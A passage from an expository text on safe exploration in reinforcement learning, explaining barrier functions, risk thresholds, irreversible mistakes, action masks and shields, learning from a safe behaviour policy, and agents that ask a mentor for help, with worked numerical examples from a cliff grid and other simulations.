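The robot also cannot tell when it has found every unsafe action. A route that has caused no damage in 14 trips may still be unsafe, and the designer can calculate when the search is probably over only if a minimum for μ is known. Castellano and colleagues use such a minimum to bound the expected search time, but their bound is slightly too low. If one of five actions causes damage 20% of the time, an agent that picks uniformly has a 4% chance of detecting that action on each visit, so it needs 25 visits on average. The printed formula gives at most 19 if the logarithm is natural. The error arises because the proof uses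 ln(M + 1) as an upper bound on 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, when it is a lower bound. Replacing it with 1 + ln M corrects the result, and the expected search time is still finite.

### Allowing a small risk

Few real actions are free of risk, so Castellano and colleagues also consider a version in which the designer accepts a certain rate of damage. One accident is then not enough to rule out an action, so the agent keeps a score for each one. The score rises with every accident and falls with every harmless trial, and the agent removes the action when its score reaches a threshold.

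For example, suppose the designer wants to remove actions that cause damage more than 10% of the time and keep those that cause it at most 5% of the time. Each accident adds ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69, to the score, and each harmless trial subtracts about 0.05. With a threshold of ln 20, or about 3.0, the chance of ever removing an action with a risk of 5% or less is at most 5%. An action with a 20% risk gains about 0.095 per trial on average, so the agent removes it after an average of 31 to 39 trials and six to eight accidents. The test gives no guarantee for actions with risks between 5% and 10%.

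Here the number of dangerous trials is finite because the agent accepts the risk of permanent mistakes. If it wrongly removes the best action, it never tries that action again and loses reward at every later visit. An agent with even a 5% chance of this mistake is not uniformly good, so Lai and Robbins's bound does not apply to it. A stricter threshold makes the mistake less likely but requires more accidents before the agent removes an action. In simulations with 1,000 actions whose risks ranged from 0 to 20%, Castellano and colleagues found the same trade-off between trying unsafe actions less often and keeping more of the safe ones.

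### When the damage comes later

A simple ban on harmful actions misses delayed harm. For environments with many states, Castellano and colleagues therefore add a second table, B(s, a), which they call a barrier function. Every entry starts at 0, and the agent changes an entry to minus infinity if the action causes damage or leads to a state where the entries for all actions are already minus infinity. The minus infinity entries therefore spread backwards from an accident to the earlier actions that made it unavoidable.

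In the earlier example of the car that can no longer brake in time, suppose that each of its five actions leads to a crash. The agent has to crash once with each action before all five entries are marked. The next time it accelerates into this state, it marks the acceleration too, but it can no longer avoid a sixth crash. So the number of accidents is finite, but the agent may crash several times before it learns to avoid the action that makes a crash inevitable.

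The proof assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state, as in a simulator. The agent can act in 31 cells of the cliff grid, which gives 155 combinations of cell and action, nine of them fatal. If a trainer repeatedly picked a combination at random from those not yet marked as fatal, it would find all nine after about 420 samples on average, with exactly nine falls. An agent that has to walk from cell to cell might take much longer, but it would fall no more than nine times.

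Q-learning can use the barrier by setting the Q-value of every marked action to minus infinity. This avoids the problem with infinite penalties described earlier, because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state. A step to the edge of the cliff keeps a finite value as long as the edge cell has at least one unmarked action. Castellano and colleagues prove that, with the sampling method above, the Q-values of the safe actions converge to the best values that any policy can reach without risking damage.

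"Without risking damage" is a strict requirement. Suppose that, after any move on the cliff grid, a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the agent one cell south. Such gusts lower the expected reward of the route along the edge by less than 0.001 points per trip. But given enough time, the agent marks every move along the edge and takes the detour, which lowers the value of the trip by 0.66 points. If the gust replaces the agent's move instead of following it, a run of gusts can carry the agent off the cliff from any cell above it. The agent then ends up confined to the westernmost column and never reaches the goal.

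Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. It then used Q-learning to learn to reach a target, taking only unmarked actions. It reached the target on all 100 trips in every test, while an ordinary Q-learning agent succeeded on 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent learning the barrier, so it shows that knowing the dangers helps, but not that learning them first saves time or collisions.

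### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Even one accident is too many if it destroys the agent. The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a communicating environment, so they do not apply in that case. Under the divergence condition, the agent's chance of survival tends to zero as it keeps exploring. Suppose the first fall on the cliff grid is fatal, and the agent steps off each of the nine dangerous cells with probability 0.1/n on its nth visit to that cell. Its chance of surviving a million visits to each cell is about two in a million.

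*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a similar result for a much broader class of agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available to it. Suppose such an agent tries some course of action only 50 times. There is another environment that behaves the same until the 51st attempt, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is identical in both, so in the second environment it would keep passing up the maximum reward and not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore try the course of action infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least p > 0, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

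The only alternative the theorem allows is that the agent eventually has no further opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent free to act in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. The theorem also assumes that the real environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent already receiving that reward would have no reason to explore. But all the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues know of explore enough to be destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

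An agent can be asymptotically optimal even after it has irreparably damaged itself, because the definition compares it only with the best that any policy could achieve from that damaged state. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility has the same weakness.

The argument does not apply to an agent willing to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, on a scale where receiving 1 at every step is worth 1. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent believes there is about a 99% chance that the action will never pay, and another attempt would lower the expected value to at most 0.46. The agent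 therefore stops exploring and may never receive the higher reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

Without further information, no agent can both learn the best behaviour and avoid irreversible harm, as in the earlier choice between unlimited upside and unlimited downside. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) divides the ways around this problem into three groups: assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, giving it prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), notes that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful.

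### Exploring only where the agent can return

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), the agent avoids moves that would probably leave it unable to return to its starting point, but not every mistake has to be reversible. The agent has a model of the environment that assigns probabilities to whatever it does not yet know. An exploration policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return to its starting point with probability at least δ.

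A single return policy must work under this uncertainty. Suppose the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong choice leads into a trap. The agent knows that a return route exists, but it has only a 50% chance of picking it.

The requirement applies to whole policies because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. If crossing a bridge carries a 1% risk of getting trapped, one crossing leaves a 99% chance of return, but 100 crossings leave only 37%. A list of forbidden actions cannot permit one crossing while ruling out 100. Castellano and colleagues' barrier can use such a list only because its strictest version forbids any risk.

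Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition, so the agent may reject some policies that are safe.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater it couldn't climb out of. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in one. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

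| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

All three cautious rovers learned more than the reckless one because they could keep moving. Among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk explored more. No rover could explore with a required chance of 1, since its knowledge of the terrain was never certain.

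Q-learning cannot apply this test by itself, because its table contains values but no model of where actions lead. Moldovan and Abbeel also stress that the agent must be able to learn about a state before visiting it. The rover can see the slopes ahead, but an agent with a lookup table knows nothing about a cell until it has been there. However, if a designer uses a model of where actions lead to select a set of states that can all be reached from one another, and allows only actions that never leave the set, the agent's environment is again communicating, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values for that smaller environment.

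### Action masks and shields

An action mask is a list of the actions that the agent may take in each state. A shield restricts actions while the agent is running, using a model of the dangers to check each proposed action and block or replace it if necessary. With a correct mask or shield, the agent has no accidents. The designer has to know which actions are dangerous, including those that do no immediate harm but make later harm unavoidable, but does not need to know which of the safe actions is best.

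Q-learning with a mask converges to the best values that the permitted actions allow if these actions still connect all the states and the agent tries each of them infinitely often. The mask must also apply to the update. If the maximum still includes the estimate for a blocked action, an initial estimate of 0 can make a dangerous cell look attractive forever, as in the earlier example of a rule that always moved the agent north. Sarsa avoids this problem if it draws its next action from the permitted ones.

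The loss from wrongly blocking a safe action can be small or total, and the agent cannot discover the mistake in either case. On the cliff grid, a cautious designer might forbid the agent to enter the eight cells along the edge. The agent then takes the detour and loses 0.66 points per trip. If the designer mistakenly blocks the move north from the start cell, the agent can never leave it, because the moves west and south run into walls and the move east is fatal. The value of the start cell then falls from about −6.5 to −10.

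### Learning from a safe behaviour policy

The designer may find it easier to provide a safe policy than a complete list of dangers. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, a safe policy collects all the experience, and the agent learns a better policy from it. The safe policy can perform poorly as long as it is random enough to try different safe actions. The designer can write it by hand, train a neural network to imitate a controller, or fit it to recorded data that contain no unsafe states.

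The agent never sees what happens outside the safe set, so it might overestimate the value of actions it has no experience of. The method therefore replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with

λ · ln[ sum over actions b of π̃(b | s′) · e^(Q(s′, b)/λ) ].

Here π̃ is the behaviour policy mixed with a small share η of uniform random choice, and λ > 0 controls how far the agent may depart from it. Actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes have little weight. If π̃ is uniform, the formula equals mellowmax with ω = 1/λ, and it is a non-expansion for the same reason. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* proves that the values have a unique solution. This solution differs from the ordinary optimal Q-values because the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The paper states that convergence follows from standard techniques but omits the convergence proof.

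The small uniform share can make the final policy unsafe. Suppose the four safe actions in an edge cell have estimates of −3, −4, −5 and −5, and the estimate for going south is still 0 because the agent has never tried it. The behaviour policy chooses evenly among the safe actions, with η = 0.01 and λ = 1. The formula gives about −3.8, a much better estimate than the maximum of 0. But the final policy chooses actions in proportion to π̃ · e^(Q/λ), so it steps off the cliff about 9% of the time. With η = 0, it never would. The paper uses a positive η to keep its penalty well defined, but the formula above also works without it.

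This problem is less serious in FrozenLake, one of the two test environments. FrozenLake is a grid of 16 cells, several of them holes, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise. Since no reward is negative, an untried action with an estimate of 0 cannot look better than a safe action that leads to the goal. The handwritten behaviour policy never takes an action that leads into a hole, so it works like an action mask. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning learned policies that beat the behaviour policy, and the new method learned faster and varied less over five runs. The paper also describes the new method's lower values near the holes as more accurate, but the formula's result can never exceed the maximum, so it lowers values by design.

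In the other environment, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. An episode fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and the paper counts any tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. With discrete actions, the method consistently reached the best possible score, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. In the two most restricted settings, the method performed poorly because the estimated behaviour policy was imperfect. Some competing methods did better there by extrapolating beyond their data.

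The paper's strict aim is never to visit unsafe states, but there are exceptions beyond the small probability of straying mentioned earlier. A behaviour policy fitted to safe data can still choose unsafe actions, so the paper uses it only to learn from recordings, not to collect new experience. The trained CartPole policies also exceeded 9 degrees in some episodes, although less often than the competing methods at most levels of performance.

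If the behaviour policy leaves out a safe action, the agent gets no evidence about that action's value. With η = 0, the final policy never takes the action, however good it is. With a positive η, the final policy may take it, but only based on an untested estimate.

### Asking a mentor

Unlike a behaviour policy, which has to cover every situation in advance, a mentor only has to answer when asked. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor which action to take in unfamiliar situations, and otherwise mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, but it can measure how similar two states are, and it assumes that what it has learned in one state applies approximately in similar ones.

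Their main theorem covers environments with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. As the number of steps T grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its average loss per step tend to zero. The loss is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would from the same starting state. This standard is stricter than asymptotic optimality, because an agent that wrecks itself keeps earning less than a mentor that did not.

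The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average loss therefore requires 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about four million times for n = 10.

This method follows the mentor's policy and does not learn Q-values. For a finite table, though, the divergence condition suggests a way to combine a mentor with Q-learning. The agent asks the mentor on its first visit to each state and with probability 0.5/n at the n-th visit after that, and takes the action the mentor chooses. Otherwise, it takes the greedy action among those the mentor has chosen in that state. Suppose the mentor gives every safe action at least a fixed positive probability and never takes an unsafe one. If the safe actions connect all the states, the agent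 then tries each of them infinitely often, and Q-learning converges to the best values that safe actions allow. In a million visits to a state, the agent asks about eight times. It never stops asking, so a mentor that makes a fatal mistake with even a small fixed probability will eventually make one.

According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) proved that an agent in a finite environment can approach optimal reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. If the mentor never takes the best action, an agent restricted to the mentor's actions never finds it.

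Cohen and colleagues propose a less restricted agent, Mentee, which leaves all of its exploring to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor and stops needing help. It can do better than the mentor because it uses what it has learned to plan actions the mentor might not have chosen. Mentee outperformed a weak mentor in a small test environment with traps, though the experiment used an approximation because the full version considers every environment that a computer could simulate.

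Cohen and colleagues think it is better for a mentor to block dangerous actions if the mentor can reliably recognise them, because this interferes less with the agent. But a human mentor may fail to recognise a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous and still be unlikely to carry it out. In such cases, exploring by following the mentor is safer than letting the agent try its own ideas and relying on the mentor to stop it.
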